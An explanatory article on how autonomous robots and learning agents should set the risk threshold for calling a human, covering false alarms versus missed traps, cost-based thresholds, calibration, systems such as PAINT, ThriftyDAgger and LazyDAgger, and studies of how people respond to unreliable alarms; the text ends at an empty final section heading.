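# Setting help-request thresholds: false alarms, missed traps, and what calibration can guarantee

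## What a help-request threshold decides

A help-request threshold is the level of estimated danger at which an autonomous agent stops and calls a human. Designers need one wherever a machine works or learns without constant supervision and can get into situations it cannot escape. Usually, a detector scores the danger of the current situation, and the agent calls for help when the score reaches a cut-off. Setting the cut-off too low wastes human time, and setting it too high lets accidents happen. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, describe this tension for remotely supervised robots, where frequent requests burden the operator and late ones can end in unrecoverable failure. They note that many practical systems still use static rules to raise alerts. Their baseline rule, for a robot exploring tunnels, calls the operator when the robot has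 moved less than four centimetres in twelve seconds.

### A robot arm at the edge of a table

Suppose a robot arm on a table is learning to move a mug to a marked spot. The *state* at each moment is where the gripper and the mug are and how fast each is moving. An *action* is a small motor command that changes the state, and the *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state. In reinforcement learning, a program improves the policy by trial and error, favouring actions that led to reward. Most states on the table are reversible, since some sequence of actions can return a mug from the wrong corner to its starting place. The arm cannot recover a mug that has fallen off the edge, because it cannot reach the floor.

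A *trap* is a state from which the agent cannot return to useful operation on its own. The mug on the floor is a mild trap, because anyone passing can pick it up. If the mug were a glass vial holding the only sample of something, the same fall would lead to a *final trap*, which no human can undo either.

Even rare traps eventually end unsupervised learning. If every step carries a risk of at least ε of entering a trap, the chance of still being free after t steps is at most (1 − ε)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows. At one chance in 10,000 per step, a robot arm that runs for 50,000 steps has less than a 1% chance of avoiding a trap. Shaik and Venkataraman (2026), in *REVERSAL-BENCH*, made this argument and then measured the effect with a simulated arm pushing a cube. With no resets, the share of runs that ended in a trap rose from 10% to 95% as they moved the goals closer to the table's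 edge. When they added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach, the cube left the table as often as before, but no run ended in a trap.

### Misses, false alarms and the trade-off between them

A classifier trained on labelled examples gives each state a *trap score*, which is higher when the state is more likely to be a trap or to be about to lead to one. The agent relies on this score because it cannot observe traps directly. If the score is at or above the *threshold*, the agent makes a *help request*, which means it stops and calls a human, who resets the scene, takes over, or approves or replaces the next action.

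Such a rule can go wrong in two ways. A *miss* is a trap for which no request came in time. A *false alarm* is a request when there was no trap. Suppose the arm makes 2,000 attempts at its task, and that without help the mug would go over the edge in 100 of them, a base rate of 5%. With one particular threshold the counts might be these:

| | Request in time | No request in time |
|---|---|---|
| Mug would fall (100 attempts) | 80 caught | 20 misses |
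| Mug is safe (1,900 attempts) | 380 false alarms | 1,520 left alone |

The miss rate (20 in 100) and the false-alarm rate (380 in 1,900) are both 20%. But the person who answers the calls gets 460 requests, 380 of them needless. Because falls are rare, even a modest error rate on the many safe attempts produces far more needless requests than necessary ones.

The percentages come from an illustration about breast cancer in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000). A doctor who acts on any estimated probability of cancer above 0.05 finds 80% of the cancers and alarms 20% of the healthy women. With a threshold of 0.02, the doctor finds 95% of the cancers but alarms 50% of the healthy women. If the same percentages apply to the arm, the lower threshold catches 95 falling mugs instead of 80 and raises 950 false alarms instead of 380. That is 570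 more interruptions for 15 more mugs, or 38 per mug. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on how much saving a mug matters compared with avoiding an interruption.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of traps caught against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. If the threshold is above every score, the agent never asks, so it sits at the bottom left, with no traps caught and no false alarms. If the threshold is zero, the agent always asks and sits at the top right. The doctor's two settings lie in between, one with 20% false alarms and 80% caught, the other with 50% and 95%. Changing the threshold only moves the agent along the curve, because the scores of dangerous and safe states overlap. Raising the whole curve requires a score that separates them better. The area under the curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen dangerous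 case scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Researchers often report this area, and it is a fair measure of a detector, but it doesn't show where to set the threshold.

Tests on physical robots tend to have few trials. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) reports a monitor for a stove task that caught 8 of 11 failed attempts and raised one false alarm in 8 successful ones. The miss rate was 27%, but with only 11 failures, the exact 95% interval runs from about 6% to 61%.

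### Asking after a trap and asking before one

How much a missed help request matters depends on when the request was due. If the mug is already on the floor, the agent only has to recognise this and call somebody. If it doesn't, the arm pushes at empty air until the next scheduled reset, and the wasted time and useless data can add up. Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CRONOS*, trained simulated arms on pick-and-place tasks with a scene reset only every 2,560 steps, and one such policy reached a success rate of 14%. Success rose to 64% when they added a scripted check between tasks that reset the scene whenever an object had fallen off the table or lay out of reach. The check also did better than the alternatives when every method had the same budget of 1,000 resets, so the gain did not come simply from resetting more. It needed no delicate threshold, because a script that can read the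 objects' positions can detect whether one is on the floor.

If the mug is sliding but still on the table, the request has to arrive while help can still work. This is the harder problem because the evidence is a forecast instead of an observation, and there is a deadline. Before a final trap, a miss also cannot be repaired. In *PREFAIL*, Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026) located that deadline for a robot carrying a box on a flat plate at full speed. They replayed each failed run with an emergency stop at different moments, using binary search to find the last moment at which stopping still kept the box on the plate. An alarm one step later would correctly predict the fall but come too late to prevent it.

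The deadline depends on what help is available. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) saved the simulator's state throughout 66 failed runs of one robot policy and restarted from each saved point many times to test whether the attempt could still succeed at least half the time. When the policy carried on alone, only 14 of the 66 runs contained any point that passed. When a scripted recovery manoeuvre was also available, 34 did. A state that traps an arm working alone can therefore be easily recoverable with a good helper. These failures were all timeouts, not falls, and real hardware would add breakage and delay.

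Predicting a failure accurately does not guarantee that it can be prevented. In Shaik and Venkataraman's cube-pushing task, a learned score ranked impending falls almost perfectly, with an AUROC between 0.98 and 0.996 at most settings. Yet a safety controller using that score barely reduced the falls, because the arm could not get in front of the sliding cube. They conclude that in such cases the score should be used to call a human, though a human would face the same sliding cube with less time to act.

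The choice of threshold can delay a request for help. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that thresholds set to cap the chance of a false alarm are higher than others and trigger much later, so they detect failures instead of predicting them. A designer who tunes the arm for few interruptions may unintentionally get one that asks for help only after the mug has fallen.

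*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) described an early system that handled both situations with separate rules. The system trains a second policy to undo the work of the first. Before each action, it estimates how well this reset policy would do afterwards; in the simplest version, the estimate is the probability that the reset succeeds. If the estimate falls below a threshold, the reset policy takes over before the action happens. If the reset policy then fails a set number of times in a row, the system requests a manual reset. In a small grid world, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without adding to the steps needed to solve the task. Eysenbach and colleagues recognized that the number of attempts before a request should depend on how bad a manual reset is. They also acknowledged that their method treats all manual resets as equally bad, although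 a broken wine glass is worse than a block out of reach.

### PAINT and its threshold of 0.5

*When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) introduced PAINT, short for "proactive agent interventions", the most direct attempt to make a learning agent call for its own resets. The paper gives the example of an arm that pushes an object off a table. It defines a state as reversible if some policy can lead from it back to the starting states. The agent does not know which states are reversible, so a human has to supply labels.

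Labelling every step would defeat the purpose, and it is unnecessary. Once a run enters a trap, every later state is also a trap, so the run switches from reversible to trapped at most once, and finding that switch is enough to label every state. The human checks the middle state, then the middle of the later half if that state is reversible or of the earlier half if it is a trap, and so on. A run of T steps therefore needs about log₂ T labels instead of T, which is nine for 500 steps and seventeen for 100,000. In a simulated maze with trenches that the agent could not leave, 3,260 labels covered 200,000 visited states, while the safety methods used for comparison needed a label for every state. The maze reset every 500 steps, so this comes to about eight labels per episode, close to the predicted nine.

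A small neural network learns from these labels to predict reversibility, and PAINT uses its predictions twice. During learning, any step into a predicted trap earns less than the worst ordinary reward, which teaches the policy to avoid such steps. Xie and colleagues prove that if the prediction is never off by more than δ, the resulting policy falls short of the best one by at most 2δ(R_max − R_min + ε)/(1 − γ)². Here R_max and R_min are the largest and smallest rewards, ε is the extra penalty, and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step's reward relative to the previous step's. The bound shows that more accurate predictions reduce the maximum shortfall, but it shows little else. With γ at 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, no extra penalty and an error of 0.01, it allows a shortfall of 200, although the best possible total is 100.

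PAINT also uses predicted reversibility to decide when to request help. The agent calls for a reset when predicted reversibility drops below 0.5, equivalent to a trap score (one minus predicted reversibility) above 0.5. In the manipulation tasks, the agent first makes 300 random moves to collect more examples of being stuck. This makes sense when a mug is already on the floor, but if the mug is still at the edge, the random moves could knock it off. PAINT's request rule therefore suits cases where the agent is already trapped and a human can free it.

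PAINT worked well in that case. In one manipulation task, the agent had to carry a mug to one of four goals without dropping it outside a boundary; in the other, it had to insert a peg that could roll off a narrow table. PAINT used 80 resets on the mug and 124 on the peg, roughly one for every 25,000 steps, and requests became rarer as training went on. Earlier methods needed up to fifteen times as many. A method with no rule for requesting help used only ten resets but made no meaningful progress, so a low reset count does not by itself show that a method works. Both tasks were simulated, and the mug agent started with fifty demonstrations in each direction and 1,000 examples of trap states. Lee (2025), in *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments*, has since removed the need for task-specific knowledge of traps by recognising them from how the agent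 behaves in them, and reports fewer manual resets than existing methods.

Xie and colleagues warn that when traps appear only late in training, the classifier may produce false positives that greatly delay the next intervention, a problem that matters more outside their test tasks. Their "positive" means "reversible", so these errors are missed traps. A classifier that has seen few traps labels a new one reversible, and the agent stays in it without requesting help. In the maze, the trained classifier made the opposite error, marking nearly everything off the path to the goal as a trap, including many harmless areas. This did no damage, and even helped, because the agent had no reason to go there. With a different policy, the same classifier would have raised constant false alarms. Measured error rates carry over to new cases only if those cases resemble the old ones (statisticians make this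 precise as exchangeability), and a learning agent keeps changing where it goes.

Xie and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 on predicted reversibility. The most cautious, 0.9, could do worse, while 0.5 gave high success with few resets on every task. Among the rival methods, they set one detector's threshold to 0.8 on the manipulation tasks, and Leave No Trace's to 0.1 on the mug task and 0.005 on the peg task. These thresholds need not agree because the scores measure different things, but each was set for particular simulated tasks, and none was derived from a stated weighting of false alarms against missed traps.

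If a trap score is a true probability, a trap becomes more likely than not at 0.5, but that is the right point to ask for help only when a miss is exactly as bad as a false alarm. That may be true for a mug on a carpet, but it cannot also be true for the vial. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) shows how far a threshold can move once the penalties are given numbers. The robot in the paper has already failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. If a wrong repair is counted as ten retries and a question as three, the robot should ask whenever its diagnosis has less than about a 59% chance of being right. If a question is counted as six retries, the figure drops to 24%, and at ten the robot should never ask. This leaves open what threshold, if not 0.5, an arm at the edge of a table should use.

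## Deriving the threshold from the costs of asking and of failing

The threshold comes from comparing two expected losses. Let p be the probability that the agent enters a trap if it continues alone, M the cost of that trap, and H the cost of a help request. Help can fail, so let r be the chance that it averts a trap that would otherwise have happened. If the agent continues, it loses pM on average. If it asks, it loses H whatever happens, plus M whenever a trap was coming and the help failed, which adds p(1 − r)M. Asking is the cheaper choice when H + p(1 − r)M is less than pM, which simplifies to

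p > H/(rM).

Suppose that a request takes five minutes of someone's time, and that a falling mug jams the arm and loses 5,000 minutes of work, about three and a half days. If help always succeeds, the threshold is 5/5,000, or 0.001. At that threshold, 999 of every 1,000 borderline requests are needless, but the 1,000 requests still break even because they take 5,000 minutes in total and prevent one loss of 5,000 minutes.

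The effectiveness of help matters as much as the two costs. If a human saves the mug only half the time, the threshold doubles to 0.002, and if the human saves it one time in twenty, the threshold rises to 0.02. Once rM falls below H, the threshold exceeds 1 and the agent should never ask, even if the mug is certain to fall. In Shaik and Venkataraman's task, r would be close to zero for a human called too late to stop the sliding cube.

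The rule also determines which of the two thresholds to use in the earlier example of 2,000 attempts. The lower threshold saved 15 more mugs but raised 570 more false alarms, so it led to 585 more requests in all. At five minutes each, those requests take 195 minutes per additional mug saved. That is worthwhile if a fall takes three and a half days to deal with, but not if somebody can sweep up the pieces in ten minutes.

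M can differ between states. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a genuine payment costs the bank $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one gains it $20, approving a genuine one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $50 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds 23%, but a $1,000 payment when it exceeds about 4%. Likewise, an arm that handles both mugs and irreplaceable vials needs a lower threshold for the vials, even if the same detector scores both.

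### What counts as the cost of a request

Textbooks usually charge only for mistakes. A false alarm costs F, a miss costs M, and a correct decision costs nothing. Continuing then loses pM on average and asking loses (1 − p)F, so the threshold becomes

p* = F/(F + M).

*Imbalanced classification* (Feng, Zhou and Tong, 2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, gives this as the best rule when the two errors differ in cost. The threshold is 0.5 when the costs are equal, which is the assumption behind PAINT's use of 0.5. Elkan points out that standard learning algorithms maximise accuracy and therefore use 0.5 implicitly, so designers can end up with this threshold without choosing it.

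If a request takes 5 minutes and a missed trap wastes 5,000 minutes, the textbook threshold is 0.000999, practically the same as before. The two formulas differ more when traps are mild. If a request takes five minutes and a missed trap wastes five, the textbook threshold is 0.5, while the first formula gives 1, which means never asking. They differ because a correct request also takes up the human's time, which only the first formula counts. Suppose a mug lands on the carpet, so someone has to spend H minutes fetching it anyway, and the arm stands idle for another D minutes. The trap then wastes H + D minutes in total, and the first formula gives H/(H + D), which is the textbook formula with D in place of M. Both formulas are correct as long as M in the textbook version includes only the time lost beyond the visit itself.

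The two are easy to mix up. Elkan found this mistake in the cost table of a widely used German credit dataset, which charged 5 for lending to a bad customer, 1 for turning away a good one, and nothing for either correct decision. A refusal leaves the bank's cash unchanged whoever the applicant is, so the two refusals should have the same entry. Elkan compared a bank that meets one customer of each of the four types in the table with a bank that makes four good loans. Their assets really differ by 8, but the table gives a difference of 6. The remedy is to measure every outcome from the agent's position just before the decision.

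### Chow's reject rule

The rule predates learning robots. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and could reject one that was too worn or smudged to identify instead of guessing. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the resulting general rule that a classifier should reject when its best guess has a higher expected loss than rejecting. If continuing is the guess and asking is the rejection, the expected loss of continuing is pM, and the agent asks when pM exceeds H. This is the rule derived above with r equal to 1.

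With two classes, a cost of 1 for an error and a cost of c for a rejection, a character reader accepts one label when its probability is above 1 − c, accepts the other when it is below c, and rejects in between, where it is uncertain. A robot arm should also request help when it is certain that it is in a trap, because calling someone is the only useful response. Its requests therefore cover every trap probability from the threshold up to 1. A monitor that measures only uncertainty can fail to request help in a state that is plainly a trap.

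Chow returned to the subject in a 1970 paper, reprinted in Agrawala's collection *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), and showed that the slope of the curve relating errors to rejections equals the threshold. For the arm, ten more requests prevent about one more trap at a threshold of 0.1, while at 0.001 it takes about a thousand. The first requests prevent the most traps, and Chow observed that removing the last errors generally requires rejecting too many cases.

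### Why the score must be a probability

Since the rule compares p with a ratio of costs, p must be a *calibrated probability*: of the states that score 0.001, one in 1,000 should lead to a trap. Accurate ranking is not enough. Halving every calibrated probability leaves the AUROC unchanged, but an agent with a threshold of 0.001 would then ask for help only when the true chance of a trap is at least 0.002.

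An error in the score matters only if it moves the score across the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with a rejection cost of 0.2, where once a label's probability is known to be above 0.8, it doesn't matter whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Similarly, an arm that mistakes 0.30 for 0.40 asks for help either way. But if it mistakes 0.0012 for 0.0008, an error 250 times smaller, it fails to ask when it should.

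That error loses only one minute on average, because continuing loses six minutes and asking takes five. The errors that waste the most time are large ones that put the score on the wrong side of the threshold. If the true chance of a fall is 1% and the detector gives 0.0005, the arm continues, which saves five minutes but has an expected loss of 50. An overestimate can waste at most the five minutes a request takes. When traps waste a lot of time, a designer should therefore worry much more about scores that are too low than about scores that are too high.

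Scores this small are also hard to check. If 1,000 states each have a true risk of 0.001, there is a 37% chance of seeing no trap. It takes about 3,000 trap-free cases to show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.001.

Many classifiers give poor probability estimates. Elkan notes that naive Bayes, a simple classifier that treats its inputs as independent, tends to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 while ranking cases correctly. Elkan advises keeping the ranking and finding by experiment the score that corresponds to the desired probability. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

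Because traps are rare, engineers often train a detector on equal numbers of traps and safe states, which distorts its probabilities in a way that can be corrected exactly. If traps make up one state in 1,000 in use, a score of 0.5 from that detector corresponds to a true probability of 0.001. A cut-off of 0.5 would then be exactly right for the arm with the 5,000-minute trap. Elkan proved the general formula, which multiplies the detector's odds by the ratio of the base-rate odds in use to those in training. The proof assumes that only the proportion of traps changes, and that traps and safe states look the same as they did in training. Elkan nevertheless recommends training on the data without rebalancing and applying the threshold to the resulting probabilities, because rebalancing has little effect on several standard learning methods.

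### Capping misses or requests instead of pricing the trap

Often nobody can supply M. Franc and colleagues mention cases where the costs of errors and of rejections come in different physical units. Feng and colleagues write that assigning costs is sometimes "difficult or immoral", and describe a workaround that sets the cost ratio to the ratio of class sizes. The arm has 19 safe attempts for every fall, so a miss would count as 19 false alarms and the threshold would be 0.05, which is the base rate of falls. But this weights a trap by its rarity instead of the harm it does. If falls became ten times rarer, each would count as roughly ten times worse, even though it did the same harm.

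A designer who won't name a price can fix one of the outcomes instead:

| What the designer chooses | Where the threshold goes | What is left to vary |
|---|---|---|
| The costs H and M, and the estimate r | H/(rM) | Misses and requests |
| The highest acceptable miss rate | As high as that miss rate allows | Requests |
| The number of requests | As low as that number allows | Misses |

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) describes the *Neyman-Pearson* approach, which keeps the more serious error (here, misses) below a level that the user chooses, such as 5%, and makes the other error (false alarms) as rare as possible. In the example of 2,000 attempts, a 5% cap on misses gives the lower threshold and 950 false alarms, and a 20% cap gives the higher threshold and 380. Unlike H/(rM), this threshold cannot be calculated from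 the designer's preferences alone, because it depends on how the detector scores real traps. Finding it from a limited number of recorded traps, with a guarantee that misses stay under the cap, is a separate statistical problem.

Franc and colleagues proved that penalizing each rejection, capping the risk and capping the number of rejections all lead to the same kind of rule. The best policy rejects cases above some level of expected loss and accepts those below it, choosing at random if many cases fall exactly at that level. The three formulations differ only in how they set the level, so every cap implies a penalty for rejection. A laboratory that chooses the 5% cap, and so a threshold of 0.02, acts as if one fall were as bad as 50 requests, assuming that help always works. Calculating this ratio is a useful check on whether a cap is reasonable.

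Franc and colleagues cap the risk, meaning the average loss among accepted cases, which is different from the miss rate. With the higher threshold, the arm's miss rate is 20%, but only 1.3% of its 1,540 unassisted attempts end in a fall. The arm therefore meets a requirement of "at most 2% failures" if that means falls as a share of unassisted attempts, but far exceeds the limit if it means the miss rate.

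### ThriftyDAgger and the limits of a budget

Chow's 1957 paper already offered the budget version, which minimises errors for a given rejection rate. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to robots that learn by imitating a human who sometimes takes over. The human sets a budget, the share of time steps at which the robot may ask for help. The robot scores each state for risk and novelty. Risk is one minus the estimated chance of completing the task, with later success counting for less. Novelty is measured by how much several copies of the policy, trained on different samples of the data, disagree about what to do. For a budget of 1%, the threshold on each score is its 99th percentile over all the states the robot has visited, and the robot asks for help when either score exceeds its threshold.

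In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, with a budget of 1%, the novelty score triggered calls at 1.15% of steps and the risk score at 0.79%. Each rate is near the target, but if the two sets of calls do not overlap, the human received nearly twice as many as a 1% budget implies. ThriftyDAgger still worked well. The robot it trained succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for a robot trained while a human watched constantly and chose when to step in. Ten volunteers then supervised three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, they intervened 7.9 times on average and the robots completed 9.2 tasks, compared with 10.0 interventions and 5.1 tasks for the next best method that let robots call for help.

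A budget fixes the human's workload but does not limit the miss rate. Suppose the arm may make 20 requests in 2,000 attempts. If five mugs would fall, a good detector can catch all five and make 15 unnecessary calls. If 100 would fall, even a perfect detector misses 80. Percentile thresholds make this hard to notice, because when the robot meets more dangerous situations, its scores rise and the threshold soon rises with them. A robot that has learned to avoid traps altogether keeps calling at about the same rate. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget could be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. This may be unavoidable, but the risk of a mug falling is no lower at night. A budget makes most sense where human time is strictly limited and misses are tolerable, and it is a poor safeguard against final traps.

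### Separate thresholds for calling and releasing the human

If the agent uses the same threshold to call a human and to take back control, control will pass back and forth whenever the score hovers around that threshold. SafeDAgger, an earlier system, had this problem because it handed over when a classifier gave at least a 0.5 probability that the robot's action would differ too much from the human's, and took back control as soon as that probability fell below 0.5. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) keeps the rule for handing over but changes the rule for taking back control. While the human is in control, the robot can measure the difference between its proposed action and the human's instead of predicting it, and it takes over again only when that difference falls below a stricter limit. The gap between the two limits is a *hysteresis band*, which thermostats also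 use to avoid switching a boiler on and off every few seconds.

The benefit shows up in the human's total time, L·C + D, where C is the number of switches, L the time each switch takes and D the time spent in control. Each intervention involves two switches, so ten interventions of two actions each take 20L + 20, while two interventions of ten actions each take 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as ten actions, the totals are 220 and 60.

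Separating the time spent calling someone from the time spent keeping them there also explains why the second threshold should be lower. Calling someone to the arm takes five minutes, but once they are there, keeping them for another six seconds adds only 0.1 minutes. If a trap loses 5,000 minutes, staying is worthwhile when the risk during those six seconds is above 0.00002, one fiftieth of the threshold for calling.

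In three simulated walking and running tasks, with another trained program playing the human, LazyDAgger reduced switches by 79%, 56% and 46% compared with SafeDAgger. LazyDAgger's interventions were longer, however, so it saved time no matter how quick a switch was in only one task. In the other two, it saved time only if a switch took longer than 4.3 actions in one and 7.6 in the other. On a real robot that smoothed and folded cloth under a human supervisor, LazyDAgger succeeded in eight of ten trials with 21 switches, and SafeDAgger in two of ten with 53. In both of LazyDAgger's failures, the robot did not ask for help when it needed it. A second threshold cannot prevent such failures because it improves only the help that follows a request.

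### Asking now or asking later

So far p has been the chance of a trap "if the agent continues", without specifying for how long. An agent that doesn't ask now can usually still ask at the next step, so treating the decision as a single choice can make the agent ask too early or not at all.

Suppose the mug is sliding slowly and has a 1% chance of falling if nobody ever intervenes. That is ten times the threshold of 0.001, so under the simple rule the arm calls at once, which takes five minutes of human time. But in 98% of cases the mug will have stopped by the next step, so the arm could wait and call only in the other 2%. Waiting uses 0.1 minutes of human time on average, plus any expected loss from the delay. If help one step later still always works, waiting is far better. If the delay lowers the chance of a successful rescue from 100% to 90%, it adds an expected loss of five minutes,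 and calling at once is slightly better.

The opposite error occurs when a small risk persists. Suppose the arm is working near the edge of the table, with a 0.0005 chance of a fall at each step. This is below the threshold, so an arm that looks only one step ahead never calls. But over 100 steps, the chance of a fall is 4.9% and the expected loss is 244 minutes. One five-minute request to move the work to the middle of the table would have removed the risk.

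Under the exact rule, the agent should ask for help when the expected total cost of asking now is lower than that of taking one more step alone. Both totals assume the best decisions afterwards, and the total for continuing includes the option of asking later. The fixed threshold is the special case in which the agent gets only one chance to ask and the request affects only the trap in question.

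These values rarely have a closed form, but an agent can learn them from experience. Jiang and colleagues trained a program to do this for the tunnel-exploring robots whose fixed alert rule appeared earlier, using recordings of 134 simulated missions. The program uses the last 100 time steps of movement, progress and local maps to estimate the value of asking and the value of continuing, then chooses the action with the higher value. Two other outputs predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a human's help would add, which plays a similar role to r in the formula.

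The designers still had to assign reward points to requests. The robot earned between 6 and 11 points for a request that led to progress and lost a point for one that led to none. When nobody responded, it gained a point if it stayed stuck and lost one if it freed itself. The balance between false alarms and misses therefore depends on these numbers, even though the program contains no threshold.

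Jiang and colleagues compared the learned policy with three alternatives in 100 simulated missions: the fixed rule with tuned settings, a rule with thresholds of 0.2 on the two predictions, and LinUCB, which learns the immediate reward of asking but does not plan ahead. With simulated expert operators, the learned policy explored 232 square metres, compared with 199 for the fixed rule, 219 for the two-prediction rule and 224 for LinUCB. It covered 21 square metres per request, compared with 8, 15 and 17 respectively. The ranking was the same for novices.

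The full policy's advantage came from combining planning ahead with an estimate of how useful the human would be. When the researchers removed the two predictions during training and kept only the learned values, the policy explored less than LinUCB did. It covered 220 square metres with experts, and 199 with novices compared with LinUCB's 206, although it still covered more ground per request.

Twenty volunteers then supervised a real four-legged robot outdoors for ten minutes under each of three conditions, while also checking the robot's object detections. The robot explored 569 square metres with no alerts, 596 with the fixed rule and 678 with the learned policy. The learned policy made 10.7 requests per session, compared with 17.0 for the fixed rule, and 63% of its requests led to an intervention and measurable progress, compared with 47% for the fixed rule. Participants also reported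 a lower workload, but their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between conditions. The study did not test the other two alternatives on the real robot. A stuck robot in these missions mostly lost time, so the recordings contained many failures to learn from. Final traps would be much rarer in such data, and collecting more examples would require causing more of these traps.

### Traps with no finite cost

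Some people would refuse to put any finite cost on a final trap, such as the loss of the vial. As M grows, the threshold H/(rM) shrinks towards zero. No real state has a risk of exactly zero, so with an infinite M the agent should ask at every step, which amounts to remote control and leaves the detector with no use.

An infinite M causes a worse problem. If help can fail, asking also risks losing the vial, so both options have an infinite expected cost and the formula cannot rank them. Comparing only the probabilities of loss, and ignoring human time, would favor leaving the vial in its cupboard, because people can drop it too. A laboratory that takes it out has accepted some risk, so it is treating the loss as finite, even if it cannot say how large.

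In practice, the laboratory can set a tolerable risk of losing the vial instead of putting a price on it. It might accept one chance in 1,000 of losing the vial during a job of 50,000 steps. Spread evenly, that allows a risk of two in 100 million per step. Using that figure as the threshold, with requests that take five minutes each, would mean treating the loss of the vial as equivalent to 250 million minutes of work, or about 475 years. An even spread is wasteful because most steps take place far from the edge and carry almost no risk. The arm can therefore use a higher threshold near the edge and still keep the total risk within one in 1,000.

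Any threshold derived from a tolerance still implies a finite value for the sample, but people can debate and defend "one chance in 1,000" without agreeing on that value. For a final trap, the tolerance should apply to the whole job, not to the miss rate. If misses are independent, an agent that misses 5% of traps has a 5% chance of losing the vial on a job with one trap and about a 40% chance on a job with ten.

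## How false alarms change the human's response

The five minutes counted for each false alarm so far cover only the time someone spends answering it, not its effect on how they respond to later requests. A person who has just answered a hundred needless requests may answer the next one late or not at all, even if it is real.

### Why most requests are false when traps are rare

Suppose the arm meets a trap once in 10,000 steps, and its detector misses 5% of traps and raises a false alarm on 1% of safe steps. Over those steps, the detector produces on average about 100 false alarms and 0.95 correct requests, so only about one request in 106 involves a real trap. For half of the requests to involve real traps, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about one in 10,500 safe steps. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) observed in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that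 even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

The share of alarms that are real, called the *positive predictive value*, depends on the base rate as well as the detector. If the arm learned to avoid nine traps in ten while the detector stayed the same, only about one request in 1,050 would be real. The arm would be safer and would request help about as often, but its supervisor would have even less reason to take a request seriously.

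### Experiments with unreliable alarms

People adjust to unreliable alarms, though not always sensibly. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that about 90% of participants matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true. If a quarter of the alarms are true, someone who does this answers a quarter of them. If they can't tell true alarms from false ones, they also ignore three-quarters of the real emergencies.

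*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm marked containers as faulty, and the participants decided whether to send each one for rework while also doing sums to order supplies. The detector always caught 80% of the faulty containers and raised false alarms on 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only the base rate of faults, from about 5% to about 82%, so the share of alarms that were true ranged from 10% to 90%. The results supported the argument of Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) that the same alarm system can lead to very different behaviour when the base rate changes.

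In the first experiment, 56 participants had no way to check whether an alarm was true. After practice, they answered nearly all alarms when at least 70% were true, but only about 16% when 10% were true. Alarm reliability accounted for 54% of the variation between people. Among the 35 participants whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them. This "cry wolf" effect was reasonable here, because missing a real problem and answering a false alarm each lost two points. With equal penalties, the cost rule puts the threshold at 0.5, and an alarm that is true 10% of the time falls well below it. A supervisor guarding an irreplaceable vial should answer such an alarm, but may still judge it by how disruptive the interruption is.

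The effect almost disappeared in the second experiment, where 80 participants could check a container's readings in about eight seconds. Even when 90% of the alarms were false, participants checked most of them and made the right decision 98% of the time. Lengthening the check to about 14 seconds made little difference. But when participants had a third task, the group with 90% false alarms again ignored most alarms. For the arm, this suggests sending a picture of the mug with each request and not giving one supervisor too many robots to watch.

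False alarms can also slow people down without making them ignore the alarm. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to follow a target with a joystick while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred in half of 80 trials. One group had an aid that caught all 40 failures but also raised 32 false alarms. These students agreed with 93% of the true alarms, close to the 96% among students with a perfect aid, but they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for the perfect-aid group. Students with no aid took 0.91 seconds on the same kind of trial and were better than the false-alarm group at telling failures from normal readings.

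People detected failures more slowly and less accurately with an aid that never missed one than with no aid. They also did worse at the joystick task while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept looking at the gauge. Another aid, which missed 32 failures but raised no false alarms, harmed failure detection less. Each group had only about eight people, and the first aid's false alarms made up 44% of its alarms, far below the 99% in the arm's case.

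### Alarms in hospitals, air traffic control and cars

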